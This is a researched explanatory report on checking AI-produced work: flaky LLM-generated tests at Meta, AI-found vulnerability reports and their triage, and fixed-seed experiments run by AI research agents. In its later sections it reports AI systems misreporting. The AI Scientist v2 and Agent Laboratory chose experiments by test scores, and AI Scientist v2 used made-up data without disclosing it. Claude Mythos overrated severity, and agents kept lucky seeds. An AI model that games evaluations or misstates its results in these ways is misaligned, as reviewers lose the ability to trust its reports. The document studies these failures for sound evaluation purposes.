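The paper reports that engineers accepted 73% of the recommended tests, which seems to exclude the ones nobody reviewed. Over three events, TestGen-LLM submitted 339 code changes, nearly all containing a single test. Engineers accepted 196, or 58% of all the changes submitted and 74% of those they either accepted or rejected.

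### What five runs miss

The table shows how often a test gets through five or 30 independent runs.

| Chance of passing one run | Survives 5 runs | Survives 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | almost never |
| 85% | 44% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% |

Five runs remove most tests that fail about half the time but miss most that fail only occasionally. Occasional failures matter because a large company runs its tests constantly. If 100 accepted tests each fail independently on 1% of runs, a developer who runs the whole set has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. The developer then has to work out whether the new code caused it.

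Runs are not always independent. Suppose a test increases a counter and doesn't reset it, so it passes on the first run in a process and fails on the second. Running it twice in the same process will always reveal the problem, but if the pipeline starts a fresh process for each run, the test will pass every time.

The published figures do not show how many tests the repeated runs removed at Meta. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) put the share of built tests that went on to pass reliably at 76% (57 divided by 75), and point out that the other 24% include tests that failed all five times, which are not flaky. The 76% also comes from figures counted by class, so it is not really a share of tests. A pipeline can record how many tests the repeated runs remove by logging tests that fail the first run separately from those that pass it and fail a later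 one.

### How often generated tests are flaky

Berndt and colleagues directly measured the share of tests that were flaky. They adapted Meta's method to four database systems and used two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, to generate tests at a temperature of zero. They ran each test 30 times. The table shows flaky tests as a share of passing tests for the generated tests, and as a share of all tests examined for the existing tests.

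| Database | Existing tests | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 5 of 1,678 (0.30%) | 6 of 1,773 (0.34%) |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 1 of 550 (0.18%) | 4 of 560 (0.71%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 (0.003%) | 6 of 52,276 (0.01%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 (0.07%) | 47 of 100,794 (0.05%) |

Generated tests were flaky more often in most of these comparisons, but the numbers are small, and developers have had years to fix or delete flaky existing tests. The SQLite and DuckDB totals also count a test once for each database configuration it runs under. Thirty runs miss most tests that fail 1% of the time, so the true rates of flakiness are probably higher.

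Ordinary failures were far more common than flakiness. Of the 2,975 SAP HANA tests GPT-4o wrote that compiled, 1,297 did not pass and only five were flaky, so a single run would have filtered out nearly all the bad tests in that experiment. Repeated runs are still useful because a flaky test that gets in can waste developers' time for years, whereas a broken one fails at once.

Of the 115 flaky generated tests, 72, all for DuckDB, assumed that results would come back in a particular order. One test combines two rows with a command that removes duplicates without preserving their order, then expects the rows in the order it listed them. Adding an ORDER BY clause would fix it. Twelve tests left something behind that affected the next run, as with the counter above, and nine had problems with parallel tasks. Four depended on random numbers. One draws 10,000 random values without fixing the seed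 and expects a measure of their spread to be 250, which is about right on average but not for every draw.

Some of the flakiness came from the tests in the prompt. Nine of the 12 tests that left something behind were for a single SAP HANA file, whose existing tests had the same fault. To see how often models copy such faults, Berndt and colleagues added an assertion to the existing tests that made each one fail at random half the time, then generated new tests from them. GPT-4o copied the assertion into 69% of its new tests for SAP HANA and 42% of those for MySQL. Mistral Large copied it into 78% and 58%, respectively. Five runs would remove 97% of tests that fail this often, but would miss most tests with a fault that rarely causes a failure. Berndt and colleagues recommend fixing flaky tests before showing them to a model.

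Researchers also asked GPT-4o to generate tests again for the files where it had produced flaky ones. Of the 42 flaky DuckDB tests, 37 reappeared in the first repetition and 40 in the second. These tests would have looked reliable if judged by regeneration alone, because the model proposed much the same tests each time. Only running them repeatedly could show that they were flaky.

### A test that passes because the code is wrong

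*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) gives an example of a test that passes every time even though the program has a bug. Each new product in a database should start with an empty list of suppliers, but the program stores None, Python's value for "no value", instead of a list.

One test asserts that "not locs" is true, where locs is the list of supplier locations. Python treats an empty list and None alike in this expression, so the test passes. A better test asserts that the list exists and has a length of zero. It fails on every run because the code has a real bug that makes locs None instead of an empty list.

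TestGen-LLM's second filter would discard the better test and keep the worse one. More runs would not change this, since each test gives the same result every time. Harman and colleagues call this the Regression Only Trap. A test that has to pass on the current program can catch future mistakes but cannot reveal existing ones. They add that the worse test gives engineers a false sense of security.

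A test can do more harm if it takes its expected value from the faulty code. Suppose a bug makes the program store None, and the model copies None into the test as the expected result. The test passes all five runs and may well add coverage. When a developer later fixes the bug, the test fails, which makes the fix look wrong.

Most test generators share this weakness. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2024) note in *COVERUP* that such tools generally assume the source code is correct. When a test fails, their own tool sends it back to the model with the error message and asks for a correction, a step that accounts for nearly 40% of its successful tests. This fixes tests that need only a small repair, but if the program is at fault, the simplest correction may be to change the expected value to match the bug.

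### What coverage and the engineer add

The coverage filter removes tests that are stable but redundant. In an early trial, one of TestGen-LLM's proposals contained four tests that differed only superficially. All four could have passed any number of runs, so Alshahwan and colleagues changed the system to measure what each test adds on its own. At the first event, the median test covered only 2.5 additional lines, although one covered 1,326.

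But a test can run a line without checking what the line does. One of TestGen-LLM's tests called a function that no other test had called, and in place of an assertion it had a comment saying that somebody should add one. The test built, passed all five runs and increased coverage, but an engineer rejected it. Alshahwan and colleagues describe line coverage as only an "expedient proxy" for improvement.

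Engineers can also judge whether a test is worth keeping. At the first two events, they rejected five proposals. Two had no assertion, two tested more than one thing, and one tested a function that only returns a stored value. The team withdrew two others because the files they covered were unimportant.

The engineer's most important job is to decide whether a test's expected value is right, which repeated runs and coverage measurements can't determine. Harman and colleagues say this is why Meta sends generated tests to engineers instead of adding them automatically. It is unclear how well this works. None of the five rejections was for a wrong expected value, and an engineer who sees a tidy test with five passes and a coverage gain may not check it against the requirements. The acceptance rate shows that engineers were willing to keep the tests, but it would be the same if some of those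 tests treated buggy behavior as correct.

### Tests that must catch a deliberate fault

Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's next system, ACH, in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*. ACH replaced the coverage requirement with a harder one, that a test must catch a deliberate fault. It first asks a model to put the fault into a copy of the program, called a mutant. It keeps only mutants that the existing tests fail to catch, then asks for a test that passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The test must still build and pass consistently.

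A test with no assertion usually fails this requirement, because it also passes on the mutant unless the fault crashes the program. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) presents the technique's main benefit as exposing weak assertions and encouraging tests that check what the code does.

ACH generated 571 tests from 10,795 classes, using deliberately inserted faults (mutants) modelled on past privacy problems. TestGen-LLM's last filter would have discarded 277 of these tests (49%) because they added no line coverage, even though each catches a fault that no existing test caught. TestGen-LLM's tests caught 2.4% of the mutants, compared with 15% for ACH. The comparison favours ACH, which generated its tests to catch those mutants, but it does show that increasing line coverage is a poor substitute for targeting faults.

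Engineers accepted 140 of the 191 ACH tests they reviewed, which is again 73%. They accepted 90 of 100 for Messenger but only 50 of 91 for WhatsApp. Foster and colleagues suggest that team culture may explain the difference, which is another reason not to treat an acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

ACH still has the problem that Harman and colleagues describe, because its tests must pass on the current program. The prompt it gives the model even describes the original version as correct. If the mutant started each product with a supplier already on the list, the weak supplier test would meet ACH's requirement, because it would fail on that mutant and still pass on the program that stores None.

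### Tests that are meant to fail

In 2025 Meta also began using tests meant to fail. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for a single code change and looks for those that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. TestGen-LLM treated such a failure as a reason to discard the test.

The system reads the change, infers what the developer was trying to do, and lists ways the attempt could go wrong. For each risk, it builds a mutant of the old version and writes a test that catches the mutant. Then it runs the test on the developer's change. Of 811 tests written this way, 52 (6.4%) failed on the change, compared with 6 of 754 (0.8%) for ACH's tests, which the model writes without seeing the change.

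Most of these failures are false alarms, typically because the developer meant to change the behaviour. Fixed rules and a group of language models score each failure, and people review only those more likely to be real bugs. Discarding the lowest-scoring failures cut human review by about 70%. Becker and colleagues believe this discarded no real bugs, but they do not have a full count to prove it. They note that the scores' 98% precision in identifying false alarms is less impressive than it sounds, because almost every case was a false alarm.

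They contacted engineers about 41 failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious problems in production. The other 33 support the earlier assumption that a failing generated test is usually wrong, even after this much selection. But a pipeline that discards every failure would miss real bugs like these eight.

Flakiness causes a different problem here, because a flaky test's failure can be mistaken for a real finding. If a test fails on 10% of runs regardless of the code, there is a 9% chance that it passes once on the old version and then fails once on the new one. Requiring five passes on the old version and five failures on the new one would reduce this to about six in a million. But the check would then miss many changes that introduce an intermittent fault, since their tests would fail only some of the time. Becker and colleagues include signs of flakiness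 among their rules, but treat them as only weak evidence of a false alarm.

The engineer also has a different task, which is to say whether they expected a change in behaviour. The system describes the change, for example that an expression used to be true and is now false. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. Engineers look at the test itself only if the change surprises them, and according to Meta (2026), the tests never join the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them. The person most likely to know whether the change is correct therefore judges it while it is fresh in their mind.

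The system flags only behaviour that has changed. If the program stored None for a new product's suppliers both before and after the change, no test could pass on one version and fail on the other because of that bug, so the system would not flag it. Harman and colleagues suggest that engineers could adapt the method to search existing code for old bugs, but someone would still have to say what the code was supposed to do.

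## Requiring a working reproduction of AI-found vulnerabilities

Someone who sends a security report claims that a program has a fault. A maintainer, a developer who looks after the project and may do so unpaid, usually has to check the claim. Checking is much quicker with a reproducer, a small input or script that makes the reported fault happen when someone else runs it.

Suppose a reporter claims that an image converter crashes on files that give the wrong image width. If the report includes a reproducer, the maintainer can install the version the reporter used, open the attached file and see whether the converter crashes. Otherwise, the maintainer has to follow the argument through the code and decide whether each step is possible. Running the reproducer is re-execution, so it doesn't matter whether the model would make the same claim again.

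Linux developers ask for the simplest way to reproduce a problem and the kernel version where it occurred, according to the kernel documentation's *Reporting issues*. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it right away.

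### How curl and GitHub responded to the flood

Language models made plausible claims very easy to write. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, he says that over 15% of the reports curl received in earlier years identified real vulnerabilities, but under 5% did in 2025. The project also received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. If the 2024 share was typical of earlier years, reports of real vulnerabilities fell by at least a third while other reports more than doubled.

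Bad reports also took longer to dismiss, because they were long, detailed and plausible at first. When Stenberg asked a question, some reporters passed it to an AI system and pasted back the answer. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that many reporters now lack the knowledge to answer follow-up questions. A reproducer is useful here because it works even if the reporter doesn't understand it.

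curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026. It also left HackerOne, a service that handles such reports, but returned a month later without the payments. By April, Stenberg no longer considered junk reports a problem, and the confirmed share had risen above its 2024 level, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. This recovery is not evidence for requiring reproducers, since the project had removed the financial incentive and the models were improving at the same time.

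GitHub kept its own reward programme but tightened the conditions for submitting reports in May 2026. Reporters must now validate AI-assisted findings before sending them, include a working proof of concept (a demonstration that the fault could be exploited), and show a concrete effect on security. The rule moves work from GitHub to the reporter, but it becomes a replay check only when someone at GitHub runs the demonstration.

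Requiring a reproducer helps less when most reports are true. Robinson says in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that maintainers have faced a surge of genuine findings since spring 2026. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. Across GitHub, projects received a few hundred private vulnerability reports a week in January and over 3,000 a week for most of May, according to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability reports are arriving faster than GitHub can review them* (2026). Even if every report came with a perfect reproducer, there would still be too many for maintainers to handle.

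### Anthropic's 23,019 candidates

Anthropic has had its Claude models search widely used open-source software for vulnerabilities. It defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has sorted real findings from false ones. Outside security firms then review candidates, and maintainers receive private reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals as of 22 May 2026.

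| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 |
| Reviewed candidates that the firms upheld | 1,726 (90.8%) |
| Reports that maintainers received | 1,596 |
| Fixes that projects adopted | 97 |

The count dropped from 23,019 candidates to 1,900 because the other 21,119 were still waiting for a check, not because they had failed replay. By October, the total had passed 29,000 and people had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The reviewed share rose from 8% to about 21%, although the later count may include Anthropic's own reviewers as well as the outside firms.

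The 90.8% can't be assumed to hold for all the candidates. Echo, a software security company that compiled the May figures, points out that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample. If reviewers started with the most promising ones, the rest could be much worse.

The 90.8% figure reflects the judgement of the firms that reviewed the candidates, not the share that passed a replay. A finding can count as a candidate without a successful rerun. It may be a crash, in which case the program has misbehaved at least once, or only a suspicion based on reading the code. Anthropic's records have fields for reproduction steps and for a hash of the proof of concept, but either can be empty.

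Anthropic has since begun skipping the human stage for projects that agree. Its free service, OSS Scanner, sends the model's reports directly to maintainers, with steps to reproduce each fault and a proposed fix where possible. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) says that each project supplies a description and an isolated test environment with no internet access. Anthropic and the maintainers can therefore run a reproducer in the same environment.

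To test an early version, professional security testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects that the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report under Anthropic's usual criteria and 11 real but already known or duplicated, and they rejected one. That is an impressive result for reports that no person had filtered, but it covers only the highest-rated findings. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from reproducing the faults and how much from a better model.

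### The MDASH pilot

Microsoft's MDASH system uses a large group of specialised AI agents to find vulnerabilities. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes the steps in a trial by Microsoft and GitHub. A Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then repeatedly checked the findings by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 faults and released 14 of the fixes. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the trial, said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read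 and understand a security report.

None of these steps is an automatic rerun. MDASH has a stage that tries to produce a working demonstration, and the pilot may have used it, but there is no basis for crediting that stage with the reduction from thousands to 99. Duplicate removal and the work of seven researchers could account for all of it. Microsoft's launch figures in May were also incomplete. According to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*, the company announced 16 vulnerabilities without giving the number of candidates or the share of false alarms.

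The security company Forescout published more of its intermediate counts, which Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports. Its researchers examined ten pieces of networking software used in industrial and medical equipment. Scanners flagged suspicious code, and AI agents assessed whether an attacker could reach it. The system then tried to run the software and trigger the fault, with help from the researchers where necessary.

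This process produced 362 findings. Removing duplicates left 312, and testing and review confirmed 99 of those, or 32%. Execution was clearly part of the filter here, but because the count also includes human review, even these figures don't show how many findings a rerun alone would have discarded. The analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80.

Operators who want to know what a pipeline's replay check contributes should log at least four outcomes separately: duplicates, findings the pipeline never tried to reproduce, findings it tried and failed to reproduce, and findings that a person rejected after a successful reproduction.

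### Whether a fault has the right explanation, matters and is new

A reproducer deals directly with only one of the questions a maintainer has to answer.

| Question | How a reproducer helps | What else the maintainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does it happen? | It triggers the fault on a named version | A setup that resembles real use |
| Is the cause right? | It gives a proposed fix something to stop | Knowledge of the code |
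| Does it matter? | It may demonstrate harm | Knowledge of who could trigger the fault, and what they would gain |
| Is it new? | It makes comparison with known faults easier | Access to earlier reports, including private ones |

A crash can be real even when the reporter's explanation of it is wrong. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports that MDASH scored 96.5% on CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 known vulnerabilities, but the score counts any crash, including one caused by a vulnerability other than the one in the task. A maintainer who trusted the description in such a case could repair the wrong code.

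One way to test the explanation is to apply the proposed fix and run the reproducer again. If the program still crashes, the explanation or the fix is wrong. If the crash stops, the explanation becomes more likely, but the fix may only block that particular input. Running a second input that reaches the same fault by another route would be a better test.

A vulnerability's importance can be hard to judge even after a successful reproduction. One example comes from QEMU, a program that imitates a computer in software so that one machine can run several others inside it. QEMU can also move a running virtual machine to another host by sending a stream of data, a process called migration. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes a report of nearly 4,000 words about this feature. The report came with a test harness, written from scratch, that alters the migration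 data and triggers the fault.

After reading for a while, Bennée worked out the basic claim, that the receiving program shuts down if somebody tampers with the data and it receives junk. He could not tell whether this was a critical problem. The text was persuasive, but he thought a migration expert would probably need to assess it.

The expert would have to consider matters that the harness does not test, such as who can alter the data. The shutdown may be an acceptable response to damaged input if only a trusted administrator can alter the data, but if an outsider can, it could let that person stop other people's machines. The harness would give the same result in both cases, so repeated runs would not help the expert tell which one applies.

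QEMU's security policy excludes components that its developers never designed to contain hostile software, so a reproducible crash in one of them is treated as an ordinary bug. Nearly half of the project's open confidential reports concern code with too few maintainers, so even triaged reports may never lead to a fix. Bennée recommends that reporters cut speculation, rewrite elaborate harnesses to use QEMU's existing test framework, and propose a patch, which often makes the problem clearer than the written description does.

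Claude Mythos has often overrated the severity of the vulnerabilities it finds. Twenty-seven of its findings received an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Claude rated eight of them as critical, but maintainers and independent scorers agreed on only one. Its ratings differed from the outside assessment for 14 of the 27 findings, and 13 of those ratings were too high.

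One finding concerned Temporal Server, which companies use to run automated workflows. Mythos rated the vulnerability critical, but the maintainers gave it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need control of an area that holds a privileged internal credential. A demonstration that starts with that credential in place might work every time, but the reviewer still has to ask how the attacker would have got it.

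Sometimes the reproduced behaviour is not a fault. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, gives the example of a library function whose purpose is to run commands. Showing that it runs a command does not establish an exploitable vulnerability, which exists only if untrusted data can reach a function that was not meant to run it. Before his team reports a bug, a researcher therefore confirms that it is real, then decides separately whether it is worth reporting. Every report includes a proof of concept, and Stöckli believes that this and helping maintainers with the fix contribute to the team's 95% fix rate.

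The results for wolfSSL, another encryption library, show that a valid report is not necessarily an important one. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), the project received 74 reports from Anthropic's scanner. Two were false, and only five had received CVE entries. The other 67 may still have been useful, since a project can fix a minor bug without requesting an entry, but a maintainer with limited time would want to know which five to read first.

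Demanding proof of harm, as GitHub does, helps with this, but proof of harm is much harder to produce than a crash. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes Microsoft's use of MDASH on Linux. The 59 reports led to 38 fixes and 33 CVE entries, and the researchers demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Kernel developers therefore probably accepted many of the fixes without such a demonstration.

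Duplicate reports have become a separate problem because many people run the same tools on the same code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 that duplicates had made the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable. On 2 November, Anthropic lowered its total of findings reported to maintainers, along with two related totals, mainly because many of the findings duplicated others of its own.

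Duplicate reports of a real fault can all pass a replay check, so a pass rate that includes duplicates makes the search look more productive than it was. Anthropic's "true positive rate" counts duplicates as real, as well as findings that maintainers decide not to fix. Counting them is reasonable for measuring whether Claude is right, but not for estimating how many new repairs will result. Reproducers can help identify duplicates. If a fix for the first report also stops the crash in the second report, the two probably have the same cause.

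### Real faults that a strict filter discards

Some real faults happen only when events coincide. Suppose a bank account holds $100 and two requests to withdraw $100 arrive together. If the program checks the balance for both requests before it deducts either withdrawal, it pays out $200. If it finishes one withdrawal before checking the balance for the other, the account is already empty and it pays out only $100.

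Programmers call this a race condition. It resembles the timing problems that make tests flaky, but the fault is in the product and may be dangerous. Hacktron's *Security Advisories* lists one in GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run themselves. A logged-in user with permission to change a repository could run code on the server, but only by timing simultaneous requests precisely. GitHub has fixed the vulnerability, which the advisory rates as high severity. A pipeline that ran the reproducer once and failed to trigger the vulnerability would have discarded it.

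If a fault appears on 1% of independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1% in a single run, 63% in 100 runs and 95% in 299. A rule requiring the fault to appear on all of three runs would keep it one time in a million.

The rule for a bug report should therefore differ from the rule for a generated test. A test is supposed to pass every time, so one failure in a hundred runs is a good reason to reject it. For a vulnerability, one crash in a hundred runs can be enough to confirm it, if the reported fault caused the crash. To check this, an engineer can run the program equally often with a harmless input. If it crashes just as often, the crashes do not confirm the report.

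Raising the chance that each run triggers the vulnerability usually takes less effort than doing more runs. An engineer can put the machine under load or insert a short delay at the suspected point, which makes the harmful order of events more common. Inserting a delay changes the program, so a reproduction obtained that way shows only that the order is harmful if it occurs. The engineer still has to establish that it can occur in the unmodified program.

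Losing these faults would matter out of proportion to their number, because other people are also likely to miss them. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes them as notoriously difficult to detect and diagnose because they do not happen consistently. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) analysed 125,000 kernel bugs and found that they stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average, and that race conditions lasted more than twice as long as other types. A filter that keeps only what reproduces at once may therefore favour the faults that several other people have already reported.

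Faults that happen every time can also fail a replay check, because someone must first build a demonstration of the fault. MDASH missed 52 of the 1,507 known vulnerabilities in CyberGym. It overlooked eight, wrongly dismissed ten as false alarms, and reached the final stage on the other 34 but could not produce a working demonstration. Some programs accept only complicated file formats, and others took too long to build. In a few cases, the program crashed on MDASH's setup but not on the benchmark's, because of differences such as build settings.

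All 34 were real, and a strict filter would have discarded them. They made up 2% of the benchmark, but the share could be larger in practice, since Microsoft describes this stage as the main bottleneck on real software too. When its engineers tried newer models on the 52 missed cases, the best combination solved 23. The software had not changed, so the earlier failures came from the limits of the system trying to reproduce the faults.

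A crash requirement also suits some kinds of fault better than others. Forescout's system was best at finding memory errors and had more trouble with mistakes in logic or design, such as values that should be random but are predictable. A program with that flaw can run for years without crashing. A reproducer for it has to show that someone can predict the next value, so the pipeline needs a different definition of success.

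When a reproduction fails, it makes sense to label the finding "not reproduced" and put it in a separate queue, with the number of attempts and the exact environment, instead of deleting it. The reviewer can then spend more time on a suspected race condition in password-handling code than on a vague claim about a rarely used program.

The number of attempts also matters when testing a fix. If a fault crashes the program on 1% of runs and the fix does nothing, there is still an 82% chance that 20 reruns will show no crash.

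## Fixed seeds in experiments run by AI systems

An AI system may also propose a new training method or a trading strategy and support it with an experiment. Suppose an agent claims that its training method raises a model's accuracy from 80.0% to 81.2%. The reviewer runs the agent's script with the same seed and data and gets 81.2% again. This confirms that the agent didn't invent the number and that the script is enough to produce it. But the gain may come from the seed rather than the method, and repeating the run with the same seed can't rule that out.

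### What a seed controls

Training a neural network involves many random choices. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists several, including the split of the data into training and test sets, the order of the training examples, and random alterations to those examples. The initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are also random, as is the choice of which parts of the network to switch off temporarily during training (dropout). In a simulation, the seed may also control noise, such as random delays in a simulated computer network.

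One program can use several seeds. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes a data seed, which controls how the data is split, from a model seed. If an agent changes only the model seed, the spread in its scores doesn't show how much they depend on the split. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied the initial weights and the data order separately. Changing either alone made scores vary nearly as much as changing both.

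A seed sometimes controls less than its users expect. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, the seed set the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so the runs with all three seeds used the same example order. The paper discloses this and says that reshuffling would, if anything, widen the reported spread. A reviewer should ask which random choices changed between runs.

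Fixing every seed may still not give identical results on a GPU because of the rounding differences described earlier. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends accounting for variation across seeds.

### The best of ten seeds

Suppose the agent's new method is no better than the old one. Both average 80.0%, and scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The agent trains the new method with ten seeds and reports the best score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of K seeds is

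average + c(K) × standard deviation,

where c(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten seeds, c is 1.54, so the expected inflation is 1.54 × 0.8, or about 1.2 points. The agent can expect to report 81.2% for a method that has improved nothing.

| Seeds tried | c | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.2 |
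| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 |

Every exact replay of the best of the agent's ten seeds returns 81.2%, because the seed recreates the same lucky weights and data order. New seeds would average 80.0%. A new seed has only a 1 in 11 chance of beating the best of the ten, since each of the eleven is equally likely to score highest. The replay would look the same if the agent had run only one seed, so the reviewer needs to know how many it tried.

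Choosing the best seed for the old method too only partly fixes the problem. If both methods average 80.0% but the new one has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, its best of ten seeds will average about 82.5%, against 81.2% for the old one, so the new method will look better only because it is less consistent.

An agent can select a lucky seed without any intention to mislead. Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (Fortune, 2026), keeps a change only if the validation score strictly improves, according to *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of AI research agents. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, one reader pointed out that the last "kept improvement" on the project's chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. This is only a forum comment about one entry, but a rule that keeps any change that raises the score would accept such a change.

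*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that also compares each experiment with the current best. The agent must log every hypothesis, the exact change and the result, so a reviewer can at least count the attempts that came before the best one.

Selection errors can also carry over into later experiments. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its own code and keeps the rewrites that score better. If noise makes the system accept a useless rewrite, it judges the next one against that rewrite.

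Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured a similar effect where the luck came mainly from a small set of test questions. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, producing four versions per round, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on the same set of questions. Hu and Tang then tested the final instructions on 600 questions not used in the selection. The final score on the selection questions overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 of them, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256.

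The same problem occurred in GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. With 16 questions, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on one task where the real gain was 19.2. On a set of mathematics problems, its scores showed a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse.

Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so 64 questions are too few to confirm a small gain.

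### Fresh seeds, paired runs and new data

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) illustrates how exact repetition differs from a reliable effect. He trained two kinds of agent to find a red ball in a small simulated maze, where each agent could see only the area in front of it. Only one kind had a memory that carried information from step to step.

Before the main runs, he fixed a list of 30 seeds, three from a pilot and 27 from a set formula. He trained both agents on every seed. When he reran the three pilot seeds, the final weights were identical to the last bit. Yet across the 30 seeds, success rates had a standard deviation of 8.7 points for the agent with memory and 8.2 for the agent without. Their average success rates were 84.0% and 58.9%, and the agent with memory was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one.

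Fixing the list in advance prevents anyone from choosing seeds by their results. Running both methods on each seed allows a paired comparison, which looks at the difference within each pair. If the two methods have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and their scores have correlation ρ across seeds, then

variance of the difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

Pairing helps when a seed that raises one method's score tends to raise the other's, for example because it gives both an easy data split. It seems to have helped little here. The differences between paired scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is what two unrelated sets of scores would give. The agents had different networks, so the same seed did not give them the same starting weights.

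Reveron-Fonseca also replayed the trained agents with new random numbers for their actions. For 8 of the 30 agents with memory, this changed the verdict on whether the agent had learned the task. Evaluating with a single fixed seed would have given the same verdict each time and hidden how close these cases were.

The 25-point gap was real, but the obvious explanation for it was mostly wrong. Each attempt ended after 32 steps, and the reward for finding the ball shrank with time, so it helped to know how many steps had passed, which an agent with memory can count. Reveron-Fonseca gave the step number to an agent without memory and tested both agents on 64 new maps, which he opened only after settling the main analysis.

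| Agent | Success on new maps |
|---|---|
| With memory | 95.0% |
| Without memory, similar size, told the step number | 91.7% |
| Without memory, similar size, not told | 65.1% |

Most of the apparent benefit of remembering the maze therefore came from knowing the time. Running more seeds would only have made the original gap more certain, and finding the cause took a different experiment. That experiment covers only one task and small networks, and he added the last comparison after looking at some of the results.

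### How AI research agents choose what to report

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run experiments and write papers about them, use test results to choose which experiment to report. Test data should be used only for the final measurement, because choosing an experiment by its test score inflates that score, just as choosing the best seed does.

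Luo and colleagues took groups of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data. In the control condition, the test scores followed the same order. In the other condition, they reversed the test scores and left everything else the same. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments in both conditions. Each system made 200 choices per condition.

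| System and choice | Normal test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the best on validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst | 0% | 49% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems. If a reviewer reran the chosen experiment with its original seed, the rerun would reproduce the selected score but not reveal the other four.

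Another test looked for leaks of test data into training. Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, which should limit an honest method to about 80% or 70% accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 reported more than 97% in four of 20 runs. The researchers found no sign that it had trained on the test data, but in those four runs it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and the finished paper sometimes did not mention this. A replay would reproduce these high scores because it would use the same substitute data.

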